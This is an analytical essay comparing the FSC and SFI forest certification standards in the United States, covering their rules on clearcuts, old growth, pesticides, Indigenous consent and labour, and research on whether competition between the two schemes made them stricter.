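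The result under FSC would change if the block were a plantation on former natural forest. The 150-foot buffer would still apply, but the company could cut all 91 acres at once if it justified an opening of more than 80 acres and kept its average opening to 100 acres. It would have to leave an average of four large living trees and two standing dead ones per acre. The classification of the land can matter as much as the choice of scheme. FSC treats much of the planted forest in the United States as natural because it keeps many features of the native ecosystem, so planting alone doesn't make a forest a plantation.

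### Conversion and old growth

FSC prohibits converting natural forest to plantation or non-forest use unless the change affects a very limited portion of the forest, brings clear and lasting conservation and social benefits, and leaves areas of high conservation value unharmed. Keeping the rest of the forest certified doesn't count as a sufficient benefit.

FSC also looks at what happened to the land before the owner applied. Land converted from natural forest to plantation between December 1994 and the end of 2020 generally can't be certified unless the owner makes amends for the social and environmental harm. An owner who bought the land after the conversion has less to repair than one who took part in it. Land converted after 2020 can't be certified even if the owner makes amends, except under the narrow exception for small, beneficial changes.

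The summary by FSC US describes these rules accurately but omits an exemption that lets some small landowners certify plantations dating from 1994 to 2020 without meeting the other conditions. FSC US has an interest in presenting its standard as strict, but the summary also mentions several places where the revision relaxed the rules. For instance, owners seeking an exception to the regional limits on clearcuts and buffers now need somewhat less rigorous evidence.

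SFI also certifies plantations, along with natural forests and semi-natural planted forests, and excludes only agroforestry and woody crops grown on short rotations. It keeps land that will cease to be forest out of the certificate, but under its guidance small parcels, such as a drilling pad or the route of a power line, may remain inside. Companies "should make reasonable efforts" to keep wood from such parcels separate from their certified wood.

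That guidance mainly covers which wood a company may sell as certified, whereas FSC's rule restricts the clearing itself. FSC lets owners remove land from a certificate, for example where somebody else holds the mineral rights, but it bars certified companies from certain unacceptable activities even on their uncertified land.

FSC distinguishes between old-growth stands that people have never disturbed and those with limited past disturbance. It prohibits logging and road building in the undisturbed stands. Private owners may take some timber from the others if they maintain the structure and functions of old forest, including individual trees that shelter wildlife. On public land, FSC prohibits logging in both kinds unless it helps to maintain the stand. Tribes may log old growth on their own land under several conditions, including a record of good stewardship.

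The revised standard adds an exception for northern white cedar and black spruce in the upper Midwest. Owners may harvest old stands of these trees if their own management has increased the amount of old growth and old growth is now common in the surrounding landscape. Without the exception, owners who let forests grow old would lose the right to cut them.

FSC now also requires owners to manage at least 10% of their forest mainly for conservation. The previous standard had no general minimum. Old growth, stream buffers and habitat for rare species can count towards the 10%, so an owner with many streams may have little to add. Owners who previously relied on protected areas outside their own land have three years to comply, and owners of family forests have five.

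### Results and programmes

A rule can require a company to achieve a result in the forest or to have a programme that addresses the issue. SFI has long taken the second approach to threatened and endangered species, asking companies to have a programme to protect them. Under FSC's rule, if a rare species is likely to live on a harvest site, the company must either survey the site before work starts or proceed as though the species were present. If the species is present, the company must modify its management activities to maintain or improve the habitat.

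If a company wants to log a wet hillside where a rare salamander may live, an auditor checking the programme would look for written procedures, up-to-date records of known sites and evidence that staff use them. The company could have all of these and still log the hillside in a way that harms the salamander, if nobody had recorded one there. Under FSC's rule, the auditor can ask for the survey of that hillside or, if there was none, ask what the company did differently.

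FSC's rule also has gaps. Its notes let the company judge whether a species is "likely" to be present, so a company can avoid the survey by deciding that it isn't. FSC requires certain actions at the site, which is closer to requiring a result than requiring a written programme is, but it doesn't require the salamanders to survive. No forest owner could guarantee that, since disease or drought may kill them anyway.

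There is a reasonable case for programme rules. Auditors spend a few days in a forest whose condition changes over decades, so they often can't observe the result that matters. A good programme may also catch problems that a list of specific rules would miss. FSC itself uses programme rules for invasive species, where the owner "develops and implements a written strategy". It also uses them for monitoring. Its previous standard listed many things that owners had to monitor, while the new one mostly lets them choose and gives them a list to consider.

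The schemes differ in degree, and they differ most where FSC sets a number, because anyone can check a 150-foot buffer with a tape measure. Judging whether a programme is adequate takes expertise, access to company records and an auditor willing to fail a paying client.

### Chemicals

FSC sorts the most dangerous pesticides into categories and bans the worst "except in very limited and specific circumstances", according to FSC US. Owners may use other pesticides if an assessment shows that the product and application method carry the lowest overall risk of any effective option, including non-chemical ones.

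The previous standard generally allowed owners to use chemicals only if other methods were unavailable, too expensive or more damaging. Owners also needed special permission from FSC's international office to use any pesticide it listed as highly hazardous. The revised rules leave more to the owner's assessment, so their effect depends heavily on how closely auditors review it.

### Indigenous peoples and workers

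The two schemes word their requirements on Indigenous rights differently. Objective 8 of the SFI standard is to "recognize and respect" these rights. FSC requires free, prior and informed consent, meaning that the people concerned agree beforehand, without pressure and with full information. If logging may affect their legal or customary rights, the company "does not implement the management activities until consent has been received".

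This also matters outside reservations, because in many treaties tribes gave up land but kept the right to hunt, fish or gather plants on it. A company that owns such land may need a tribe's consent for a harvest that would damage a fishing site.

The right of refusal applies only to rights that can be verified, so a tribe whose claim is still before the courts can't use it to stop a harvest. That tribe can still expect to be consulted, and the company must take its interests into account. If a tribe with verified rights doesn't take part in the consent process, or leaves it, the company may go ahead, but it must uphold those rights and document how it did so.

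FSC's labour requirements are long but often repeat the law. They state that child labour "shall not be used" and that workers' freedom to join a union "shall be respected". According to FSC, federal law already covers all of this, along with forced labour and discrimination. Certification adds an auditor who interviews workers and checks records.

FSC goes further on pay, requiring wages that "meet or exceed" both the legal minimum and the usual rate for forest work in the area. Where no law on parental leave applies, owners must offer at least six weeks after a birth. The revised standard also defines workers as everyone who carries out management in the forest, whoever employs them. This change is important because the industry relies on contractors, and a company could otherwise meet the standard by treating a small staff well while contractors' crews did the dangerous work. One of SFI's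 17 objectives is compliance with laws and regulations.

### What the public can see

Under FSC, a summary of the management plan "is publicly available at no charge". Neighbours and others affected by the work can ask for other relevant parts of the plan. Owners may withhold the locations of sensitive sites, as well as commercial information such as timber volumes by size and age. Owners of family forests don't have to publish a summary.

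SFI also has an objective for communications and public reporting. Its audit summaries often describe work that is already finished. A plan is more useful to neighbours because they can learn what the owner intends to do while they can still object.

### Where SFI asks for more

SFI makes some demands that FSC makes only in part or not at all. It has an objective for forestry research, science and technology, and expects companies to support research as well as use its findings. None of FSC's ten principles concerns research. SFI also has objectives for training and education and for community involvement and landowner outreach.

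FSC and SFI differ in who receives training. FSC requires that everyone who works in a certified forest has the training and supervision to do the job safely and well, and larger owners must also support vocational learning. SFI's training effort extends to the independent loggers who supply its member companies, and most of these loggers also work on land that no scheme has certified. A logger who learns to build a stream crossing properly will probably do so on that land too, where FSC's detailed buffer rules have no effect.

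SFI's fibre sourcing standard certifies how a mill buys wood, which may come from thousands of small woodlots whose owners have never been audited. The mill has to promote good practice among its suppliers, for example by using trained loggers, encouraging them to follow state guidelines for protecting water and giving landowners information about replanting and wildlife. An auditor then checks the mill's programme.

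A sourcing certificate therefore provides much less information about any particular forest than a forest management certificate does. None of the woodlot owners has agreed to limit clearcuts or opened a management plan to inspection. A shopper who sees SFI's name on a package could easily miss this, because the wood may have come through a certified purchasing system but not from a certified forest. But most small owners will never pay for an audit, so a sourcing programme may be the only form of certification that reaches them.

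### The case for flexible rules

Supporters of flexible standards argue that American forests are too varied for uniform numbers. FSC's own text partly supports this. It limits clearcuts that leave no trees standing to two acres in parts of the Ozarks, but accepts that some ecosystems in the Southeast may depend on large, continuous openings. A single national limit would not suit both regions.

FSC varies its numerical limits by region and allows exceptions. To restore a forest by cutting a larger opening than the limit allows, an owner needs a plan by ecological experts, with maps and a timetable, that shows at least equal benefits for wildlife and water. The owner must also develop the plan with the people it affects. A timber company can assign its own biologists to this work, but a family with a few hundred acres will probably accept the standard limit, even where it suits the land badly.

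The second argument for flexibility is cost, particularly for small owners. FSC has responded with lighter rules for what it calls family forests, which are mostly properties of up to 1,000 hectares (2,470 acres) or with very little harvesting. FSC US says it has adapted 81 main indicators for them, up from 53 in the previous standard. Many family owners can monitor their forest without a written protocol and assess the effects of a harvest without a formal study. They still have to leave the regional stream buffers, protect old growth and obtain consent where a harvest would affect Indigenous rights.

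FSC has shown that a scheme can reduce the paperwork for family owners without giving large companies the same freedom, which weakens the cost argument as a defence of SFI. SFI's clearcut average and its reliance on state guidelines apply to companies with millions of acres, which can afford to survey a hillside or mark out a buffer. The argument that land varies is stronger because it holds for owners of any size, but it supports setting different numbers in different places better than it supports having no numbers.

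## Did competition make the industry schemes stricter in their first decade?

SFI became much stricter between 1995 and 2005. AF&PA's original text had less than a page of principles, followed by three pages of performance measures that companies could use or ignore. By 2002 a board separate from the association oversaw a standard with 118 mandatory indicators, and independent firms were certifying most of the enrolled land. FSC or its auditors already had nearly everything SFI added, which suggests that competition drove the changes. But legislators were also pressuring the industry, and SFI changed its limits on logging much less than its procedures.

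### What SFI added, and when

Barker's *A Review of the Current Forestry Audit Programs in the Northeast*, written for Maine's legislature in April 1998, compared programmes including SFI and those of SmartWood and Scientific Certification Systems, two American certification bodies accredited by FSC. Both bodies sent three to five specialists into the forest, had other experts review the draft report and published a summary. SFI's companies still reported on their own progress. Barker found that SFI had no specific guidelines on soil or traditional recreation and only general ones on biodiversity, but that it was very strong on professional competence and public accountability.

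SFI changed quickly over the next four years. The dates below come from the American Forest & Paper Association's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), Sampson, and an article in *Responsible Forest Management & the Future of Certified Wood Products* by Virga (2000), the association's director of forestry programmes.

| Date | What SFI added | What FSC or its auditors already had |
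|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Optional checks by a company's own staff, a customer or an independent firm | Compulsory audits by independent firms |
| November 1999 | Performance measures on soil productivity, recreation and other subjects | Specific soil requirements |
| 2000 | A measure on sustainable harvest levels, 75 mandatory indicators for companies with outside audits, and audit summaries | Specific rules on harvest levels, and public audit summaries |
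| September 2000 to January 2002 | A standards board, which then separated legally from AF&PA | An assembly with equal votes for economic, social and environmental members |
| By 2002 | A product label, and plans to protect known sites of imperilled species | A product label, and a criterion on rare and endangered species |

*Part II* (Wood 2001), a review for the government of British Columbia, reports that AF&PA created the board largely in response to critics who called SFI a "self-approval" programme. The association said it was "willing to risk outside stakeholders setting the standard" if this made the standard credible to conservationists. It kept that risk fairly small, since its members took 40% of the seats and four of its senior people chose the first board with two representatives of conservation funds. The industry's share of seats later fell to a third.

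Introducing a product label was a bigger reversal for the SFI. In December 2000 Virga still called chain of custody "a flawed concept in the United States", because one mill might buy from hundreds or thousands of small landowners. By 2002 companies could put an SFI label on their products.

FSC had already responded to the same supply problem with its compromise on uncertified material in labelled products. Its board made that decision in autumn 1997, according to BuildingGreen's *Wood Products Certification*. Collins Pine, an FSC-certified American company, wanted FSC to allow even more uncertified material in wood-composite siding.

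SFI's new species rule covered plants, animals and natural communities classed as imperilled or critically imperilled. Companies had to plan how to locate and protect known sites where these could survive, working with the conservation group NatureServe or a similar organisation. TTJ reports that the board then oversaw a major rewrite of the whole standard for 2005 to 2009, with public comment.

### How a published comparison can raise a standard

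Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, examined industry-sponsored standards in three countries between 1995 and 2005. The study treats them as a case of ratcheting up, in which competing schemes push each other to stricter rules. Published comparisons are central to the mechanism:

1. Environmental groups publish a comparison of the schemes, issue by issue.
2. Buyers, who don't want bad publicity, ask the weaker scheme about the gaps.
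3. The weaker scheme closes those gaps to keep the buyers' support.

If critics then compare the revised standards, the process can start again. A retailer can more easily ask why outside audits are optional than act on a general complaint that SFI is weak. The scheme has less reason to close a gap that critics don't point out, and a change on paper may be enough to satisfy buyers who never ask what happens in the forest.

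Barker's review fits this pattern on a small scale. It found that SFI didn't specifically address soil or recreation, and AF&PA added measures on both 19 months later. That may be a coincidence, since nothing shows that AF&PA was responding to the review, which was written for Maine's legislators.

A more prominent comparison, Meridian Institute's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative Certification*, appeared in October 2001. FSC, SFI and the retailer Home Depot jointly sponsored it, and Meridian, a conflict-resolution firm, mediated a panel of ten forestry experts. According to Forest Stewardship Council's *FSC Strengths Highlighted in Independent Study* (2001), each scheme appointed three of the experts and the two agreed on the other four. FSC's choices included a member of one of its certification bodies, and SFI's included people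 from the timber companies Weyerhaeuser and Westvaco. The panel compared documents and did not inspect forests.

Pro Builder's *Study Reveals Certification Superiority of Forest Stewardship Council* (2001) reports that SFI was less strict than FSC on clearcutting, old growth, endangered species, water quality and biodiversity, and had no consistent system for tracking certified wood. The panel worked by consensus and did not call either scheme superior, despite the magazine's headline.

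The Meridian findings are harder to dismiss than a campaign group's assessment, because SFI had helped to set up the comparison and had chosen three of the panellists. Also in 2001, the campaign group Fern judged the main schemes against nine basic requirements. BuildingGreen's *Fern Evaluation of Forest Certification Programs* reports that SFI, PEFC and the Canadian standard each failed most of them, though an industry scheme could object that Fern had picked the requirements.

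SFI's later species rule and product label at least partly addressed two of the gaps that the panel found, but SFI kept its 120-acre average for clearcuts and its reliance on state guidelines for streams. In 2003 a group of environmental organisations wrote to BuildingGreen that FSC had driven important improvements in rival schemes, but that FSC still had much more rigorous requirements for natural forest, including a ban on logging old growth that loggers had never entered.

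The Meridian comparison came too late to explain SFI's first outside audits or its separate board. It may have influenced the species rule, but Sampson says the board adopted that rule after asking for public comments in one of its first acts, so the panel's criticism was at most one of several.

### Why competition can also weaken a standard

A scheme responds to an unfavorable comparison only if it needs the approval of the people who read it. In *Governing through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Newsom argue that a scheme's authority depends on whether forest owners, buyers and environmental groups regard it as legitimate. In their account, people may support a scheme because it serves their interests (pragmatic legitimacy), because they think it is right (moral legitimacy), or because they take it for granted (cognitive legitimacy). A scheme without enough support can try to convert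 its critics or change its own rules to suit them.

SFI had the support of the big timber companies but lacked credibility with environmental groups and some buyers, which gave it a reason to become stricter. Environmental groups backed FSC, but it had too few forest owners, so it had a reason to relax its rules. Competition can therefore raise the weaker standard while lowering the stronger one.

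FSC's compromise on uncertified material shows the second kind of pressure, although a shortage of certified wood caused it more than SFI did. The draft national indicators that FSC US published in October 2000 may be another example. Wood found them more flexible and less detailed than recent drafts for the Pacific Northwest and the Rocky Mountains. A member of the Pacific Northwest group objected to the lack of numbers and of restrictions on clearcut size, while AF&PA complained that the draft expected too much of American forestry. However, FSC US wanted a common minimum for 11 regional standards, and that alone could explain the looser wording.

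Cashore and colleagues argue that supporters of certification should judge strategic decisions partly by whether they could later trigger a race to the top. They also want more attention to how public policy can help private schemes raise standards. On this view, a lenient scheme isn't necessarily a failure, because if it brings most of an industry under some form of audit, reformers can try to tighten the rules afterwards. The risk is that companies settle for the lenient version.

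### Small landowners in Sweden

In Sweden, environmental groups and large forest companies both came to support the FSC. WWF Sweden and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation assembled a group that drafted conservation criteria in 1994, and in 1996 they started an FSC working group. The associations of small forest owners joined the working group and then left together (Gulbrandsen 2005, *The Effectiveness of Non-State Governance Schemes*).

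The small owners objected mainly to the demands of the Sámi, an indigenous people who herd reindeer in northern forests. These demands mostly affected small owners in the north, so the large companies had little reason to oppose them. The small owners also disliked the strict environmental rules and weren't sure they could get group certificates. The remaining members agreed on a Swedish FSC standard by the end of 1997, and small owners in the south later developed a rival scheme under PEFC.

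*Sustainable Forestry in Sweden* (Gulbrandsen, 2005) found that competition for support made the two schemes more alike, but that FSC still had a greater capacity to improve environmental protection. This convergence alone doesn't prove that the industry scheme became stricter, because the two would also become more alike if the stricter one weakened its standards.

PEFC, the rival scheme in Sweden, may have been useful even with weaker rules. *Not seeing the forest for the trees?* evaluates Swedish certification by the area each standard covers as well as by its stringency. Industrial and northern owners favoured FSC, and small southern owners favoured PEFC. If FSC had been the only scheme, many of those southern owners might have stayed uncertified, in which case PEFC added some protection. It would have reduced protection if it had mainly attracted owners who would otherwise have accepted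 FSC's rules.

### Would SFI have changed without FSC?

The best evidence for outside pressure is how quickly American companies took up outside audits that AF&PA did not require. The association could be tough with its members. Besides the 1996 expulsions, it counted ten resignations that cited SFI as a reason. But it left these audits optional, and the certified area was still expected to reach 12 million hectares by the end of 2000.

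Virga said that certification had become a necessary business expense for large landowners, even though customers paid no consistent premium for certified wood. Landowners sought it mainly for recognition from customers, policymakers and environmental groups, and for the chance of better access to markets. Virga complained that "extremist environmental groups" had pressured customers into adopting purchasing policies. Virga's account is useful evidence because it comes from FSC's main competitor. A member of Conservation International, which had a seat on SFI's new board, went further and called FSC's success the major factor behind SFI's improvements.

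But the industry had its own reasons to create and strengthen SFI. The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA) began work on the underlying five-year plan in May 1993, before FSC had adopted its principles. AF&PA said that one purpose of the programme was to "improve the public policy climate for practicing forestry". That climate was a concern in Maine, where proposals involving forestry audits went to referendums in 1996 and 1997 and to the legislature in 1998. All of them failed, but a credible private programme could help companies argue that new laws were unnecessary.

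AF&PA could also have taken the idea of outside audits from elsewhere. By 2000, a lead auditor could qualify for SFI work by belonging to a firm accredited for ISO 14001. Meidinger (2001), in *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, noted that the chemical industry had also resisted outside audits, but thought that industry programmes were retreating from self-certification because it had little public credibility. If so, SFI might have done the same without FSC. But Meidinger's example of the retreat was AF&PA's own optional audits, so the wider trend is not well established.

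Norway provides a rough comparison. In 1995 the forest owners' federation and the paper company Norske Skog started a project to write national forestry standards, and included environmental groups, labour organisations and two ministries in it. So an industry-led process could involve outsiders from the start without an FSC working group setting the agenda. But the project did not begin as a certification scheme, and when its members considered certification in 1997, FSC was one of the options. Norway therefore doesn't show what would have happened without FSC.

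SFI would probably have adopted some kind of outside audit even without FSC, though perhaps later. FSC's influence is clearer in the balanced board and the product label. ISO 14001 isn't meant for labelling products, and a company worried about regulation has little need for a product label.

### Audits were cheaper than new limits on logging

According to BuildingGreen, an initial FSC audit of a large estate in 1997 cost 16 to 50 cents an acre, or $160,000 to $500,000 for a million acres. A large company could pay that and go on logging much as before if the auditors found no serious faults. But wider stream buffers or smaller clearcuts would affect its income at every harvest. This helps to explain why SFI adopted FSC's procedures more readily than its limits on logging. Meidinger judged that SFI's environmental rules imitated FSC's to some extent but were more favourable to industrial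 forestry.

AF&PA's own figures suggest that the clearcut limit required little change from most companies. The average clearcut on participants' land was 61 acres in 1995 and 66 acres in 1998, about half of what SFI allowed, though some companies may have been close to the limit. In both years, companies had planted or seeded 97% of the relevant land within two years of the final harvest.

Logger training did increase: trained loggers delivered 34% of members' wood in 1995 and 80% in 1997. Training costs money too, but it doesn't take land out of production.

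The measures on harvest levels and imperilled species were more demanding, because either could restrict how much a company cut or where. AF&PA added the harvest rule in 2000, while it still controlled the programme. The new board added the species rule in one of its earliest revisions. Creating the board was a procedural change, but it also gave conservation groups a part in writing the forestry rules.

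## Did the two American standards converge or diverge after 2008?

By 2015 researchers had reached different conclusions about how the rivalry between FSC and SFI affected their standards. Overdevest had found that competition made industry-sponsored standards stricter. In *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?*, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2015) found that both schemes were tightening their requirements, whereas they say earlier theory had predicted that the two would "converge, but never meet". Kadam (2022), in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification*, reports that some environmental groups had meanwhile left FSC over what they saw as a "race to the bottom".

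Scholars disagree about other products too. Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore (2024), in *Ratcheting up Private Standards by Exploiting Coopetition*, cite studies in which competing standards drove each other to improve, settled into separate niches, stopped improving, weakened, or converged on a middle level.

Some of this disagreement is bias, since many of the people who compare FSC with SFI support one of them. But in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) found that good scholars had also reached opposite conclusions, often because they had different ideas of what makes a standard strict and so measured different things.

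### Three ways to be strict

Judge-Lord and colleagues divide stringency into three types:

- Scope is the range of issues a standard addresses at all. A standard with a section on old growth has a wider scope than an otherwise identical one without it.
- Prescriptiveness is how far a standard sets mandatory requirements on an issue, as opposed to general aims or discretion.
- Performance level, also called the policy setting, is the threshold that a requirement sets, such as the largest clearcut allowed.

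A researcher can calculate a whole standard's scope and prescriptiveness by starting with a full list of issues that it might cover. If a standard addresses 40 of 48 listed issues and has mandatory requirements on 24, its scope is 83% (40/48) and its prescriptiveness is 50% (24/48). Performance levels can't be combined this way because they are measured in different units, such as acres for clearcut limits and feet for stream buffers.

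The types can move in different directions, as an invented example shows. Schemes A and B each get a score on four issues, at the start and again five years later. "Addressed" means the standard covers the issue but leaves the owner to decide what to do about it.

| Issue | A at the start | A five years later | B at the start | B five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream buffers | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
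| Clearcut size | Addressed | Mandatory | Addressed | Mandatory |
| Old growth | Addressed | Mandatory | Absent | Addressed |
| Pesticides | Addressed | Mandatory | Absent | Addressed |
| Issues in scope | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mandatory issues | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Researchers could correctly report that the schemes converged or that they diverged, depending on what they measure. The schemes have converged in scope, because B used to cover half as many issues as A and now covers the same number. But they started with the same number of mandatory issues, and A now has twice as many as B.

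Performance levels could support yet another conclusion. Both schemes end up with a mandatory limit on clearcuts. If A relaxes its limit from 40 acres to 60 and B tightens its limit from 120 acres to 100, the gap falls from 80 acres to 40, but every score in the table stays the same. A researcher who compares the limits would conclude that the schemes are converging, while an environmental group that watches only A would conclude that its standard is weakening.

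### Patterns of change

Even people who measure the same type of stringency can misunderstand each other, because words such as "convergence" can each describe several patterns. The 2020 study therefore tracks how the two schemes change relative to each other, separately for each type of stringency. In the invented figures below, the stricter scheme starts with 20 mandatory issues and the more lenient one with 12, a gap of eight.

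| Pattern | Stricter scheme afterwards | More lenient scheme afterwards | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Upward convergence | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Parallel rise | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Upward divergence | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Meeting in the middle | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Moving apart | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Race to the bottom | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The gap between two standards narrows under upward convergence, meeting in the middle and this race to the bottom, so a report of convergence, like the one on Sweden, doesn't by itself show whether the rules became stricter. Both standards can also become stricter whether the gap narrows or widens, so the same three researchers could report in 2015 that FSC and SFI were ratcheting up and in 2020 that they were diverging, without contradicting themselves.

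None of these patterns establishes a cause. Two schemes may become stricter together because they are responding to each other or to the same new law or scientific finding.

### Forty-eight issues, from 2008 to 2016

Judge-Lord and colleagues applied the framework to FSC's American standard and SFI's standard between 2008 and 2016. Together, the two schemes covered about a third of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States, including most of the corporate-owned land. The researchers took their list of 48 social and environmental issues from a report for the US Green Building Council, which promotes environmentally sound construction. For each issue, they examined how prescriptive the standard was and where it set the threshold.

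This comparison is harder to dismiss than Fern's because it uses a long list of issues from an outside source, while Fern, a campaign group, used its own list. But someone still had to choose the 48 issues, and a simple count weights them equally, so a scheme gets as much credit for a binding rule on a minor matter as for one that protects old growth.

The scope of both standards stayed nearly constant, a pattern the researchers call equilibrium. The two schemes also covered very similar subjects, and SFI's text often resembled FSC's. SFI had apparently done most of its catching up in scope before 2008, when it added measures on soil, recreation and imperilled species. One of the few changes came in 2010, when both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions. The researchers couldn't tell whether one scheme had reacted to the other or both to something else.

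Both schemes became more prescriptive after 2008, but FSC did so to a greater extent, a pattern the researchers call upward divergence. SFI made a series of smaller revisions, including the 2015–2019 standards, which it adopted on 5 November 2014, according to Indufor's *Assessment of the Revised Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (2016). FSC introduced a new American standard with many more requirements than its earlier national template.

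FSC's increase in prescriptiveness may be smaller than it looks. Until 2010 FSC had nine regional standards for American forests and no national one, as the forestry research group Dovetail points out. A company on the Pacific Coast already had to follow numerical limits in its regional standard. If FSC moved such limits into the national standard, the national text became more prescriptive, but the company's practices may have changed little. A comparison that starts from the old template would then overstate how much FSC's demands had grown, though it would still be right that FSC's text was the more prescriptive one in 2016.

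The researchers' comparison of individual rules shows how two schemes can cover much the same ground and still differ in what they require.

| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at work | Posted guidelines, safety terms in contracts, and records | A written commitment to obey federal safety law, and training |
| Wages | A written commitment to follow the law and pay the prevailing wage | Training on wage rules |
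| Old growth | Mapping, protection, and restoration of a portion where it would naturally occur | Support for conservation programmes |
| Public reporting and consultation | Required on public and private land | Required on public land |
| Protected areas | Conservation or restoration of a representative area of natural ecosystems | No specific policy |

Both schemes address the first four issues, so a comparison of scope alone would rate them equally on those. On old growth, an FSC auditor can ask for the company's old-growth map, while an SFI auditor can ask which programmes the company supports, but SFI doesn't require the company to identify or restore old growth on its own land. The difference on wages is smaller, because FSC mostly asks the company to commit in writing to what the law and the local labour market already require.

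Most thresholds can be compared only in words, as in this table, so the researchers gave no overall result for performance levels. Their finding of upward divergence is about how many issues have binding rules, so it is compatible with an unchanged gap in clearcut limits.

The study also leaves out auditing and enforcement. Isman found wide differences in rigour among FSC's own audit firms, which suggests that this omission matters a good deal. The gap in practice would be wider than the gap between the written standards if SFI's auditors were much more lenient than FSC's, and narrower if FSC's auditors overlooked many of the added rules.

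### Rules that cost companies money and rules that help them

The rules FSC added were also more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of SFI's may even benefit them. According to *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, the results are consistent with the hypothesis that industry-backed schemes emphasise less costly types of stringency than activist-backed schemes do.

A mandatory rule can benefit the companies that have to obey it if it makes them fund something they all need. Suppose a research programme on tree diseases would cost $1 million and be worth $200,000 to each of ten timber companies. No company would pay for it alone. If each pays $100,000, each gains $100,000 overall, but any company would gain more by letting the other nine pay. A scheme that requires every member to contribute solves this problem.

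Judge-Lord and colleagues suggest that SFI is sometimes the more prescriptive scheme partly because an industry body can use a standard to coordinate spending on the industry's shared reputation and capacity. This explanation fits SFI's requirements to support research and train loggers well, but it doesn't fit wider stream buffers, because the company that leaves the trees standing loses the income from them and its competitors gain nothing they would want to pay for.

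Estimating costs involves more judgement than counting mandatory issues, because the researchers worked from written requirements, not company accounts. The cost of a rule can also vary by owner. A limit on clearcut size, for example, costs nothing to a company that never makes large clearcuts. Cost is also a poor measure of environmental value, since a trained logger may protect a stream cheaply and an expensive paperwork requirement may have no environmental benefit.

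Still, the result matches SFI's first decade, when it adopted outside audits and a balanced board more readily than limits on logging. It also complicates the theory that published comparisons push the weaker scheme to close the gap. By 2008 critics could no longer easily embarrass SFI by listing subjects it didn't cover. The remaining gap was in how binding the rules were, which is harder to explain to buyers, and that gap grew.

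### One issue in more depth

Two of the three researchers had tried a narrower method before. *Differences that 'matter'?* (McDermott, Cashore and Noah, 2008) compared standards by their policy approach, which roughly corresponds to prescriptiveness, and by their environmental thresholds. It covered a single issue, the buffers of trees along streams, so scope was not a factor. But it included government rules as well as private ones, and examined FSC's regional standards separately.

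FSC's standards for British Columbia and the Pacific Coast both set numeric buffer widths, and British Columbia's were the most restrictive. FSC's standard for the Southeast was comparable to SFI's. Both made state guidelines on buffer width mandatory for certified owners. The Canadian Standards Association's scheme, which certifies a company's management system, had no substantive rule on buffers.

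The Southeast shows why it helps to separate prescriptiveness from performance level. Where a state's guidelines are voluntary, a scheme that makes them compulsory becomes more prescriptive without setting any numerical requirements of its own, so the state still decides how much protection the guidelines provide.

McDermott and colleagues also found that most certification standards closely mimicked the approach of the governments where they applied. Standards that covered several states or provinces resembled an average of the official rules, so they raised requirements in some places and added nothing in others. For example, if a standard required a 50-foot buffer everywhere, it would double the protected strip in a state that requires 25 feet by law but change nothing in a state that requires 75 feet. The later count of 48 issues would record one mandatory rule in both cases.

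*Setting the Bar* (McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski, 2009) found the same pattern in a wider comparison of specific forest practice rules in 47 jurisdictions around the world. Economic development, the form of land ownership and the capacity to enforce rules seemed to strongly influence how far policies differed. Environmental science alone couldn't explain the differences, and private standards were consistent with those in public policy. A scheme's rules therefore depend partly on the laws where it operates, regardless of what its competitors do.

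The narrow method is better for finding out what certification adds in a particular place. The broad one is better for comparing whole standards over time, and makes it harder to generalise from one favourable example. Someone who looked only at stream buffers in 2008 could have concluded that FSC and SFI were nearly the same or had little in common, depending on the region.

### Counting changes in the text

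Kadam's doctoral dissertation provides a separate check on the timing. In a chapter written with two co-authors, Kadam compared successive versions of FSC's international criteria and SFI's performance measures and recorded each change in the text. The table shows how many criteria or measures changed.

| Type of change | FSC, 1994–2005 | FSC, 2005–2015 | SFI, 1995–2005 | SFI, 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
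| Added | 17 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Removed | 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Split or merged | 0 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Gained terms | 0 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Lost terms | 0 | 32 | 16 | 3 |

SFI did most of its rewriting before 2005, when it was separating from the industry association. FSC mostly added criteria in that period and rewrote its earlier ones after 2005. The four measures SFI removed in the second decade dealt with buying wood. SFI was moving such rules into its separate fibre sourcing standard, so their removal doesn't mean it had stopped addressing wood purchases.

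FSC changed more than SFI in the years when its prescriptiveness was also rising faster, which is consistent with the 2020 study but doesn't confirm it, because the number of changes is little evidence of their direction. A rule becomes stricter if a scheme deletes "where practicable" and weaker if it deletes a maximum clearcut size, but Kadam would count both as lost terms. Kadam acknowledges that the figures show only structural changes, not whether the practices are good or bad.

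The two studies also looked at different FSC documents. Kadam used the international criteria, which apply everywhere, while Judge-Lord and colleagues used the American standard. According to FSC US, the revision that aligned the American standard with Version 5 of the international criteria took effect only in 2026. Much of the rewriting that Kadam found by 2015 had therefore not yet reached American forest owners through their national standard.

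Kadam also sorted the changes by subject. Of SFI's nine additions after 2005, four were ecological and three were social or cultural. FSC's 16 additions included five social or cultural ones, four on institutions such as training and public participation, and three ecological ones. SFI and the three intergovernmental sets of forest criteria in the study all concentrated on ecological changes in this period. Kadam suggests two possible causes, which the data can't separate. One is competition with FSC, and the other is the growing influence of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, an international review of the benefits people get from nature.

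### After 2016

Kadam's comparison ends with the 2015 standards, and no published study appears to have scored later versions on the same 48 issues. It is therefore uncertain whether the upward divergence continued, and the individual changes since then give mixed evidence.

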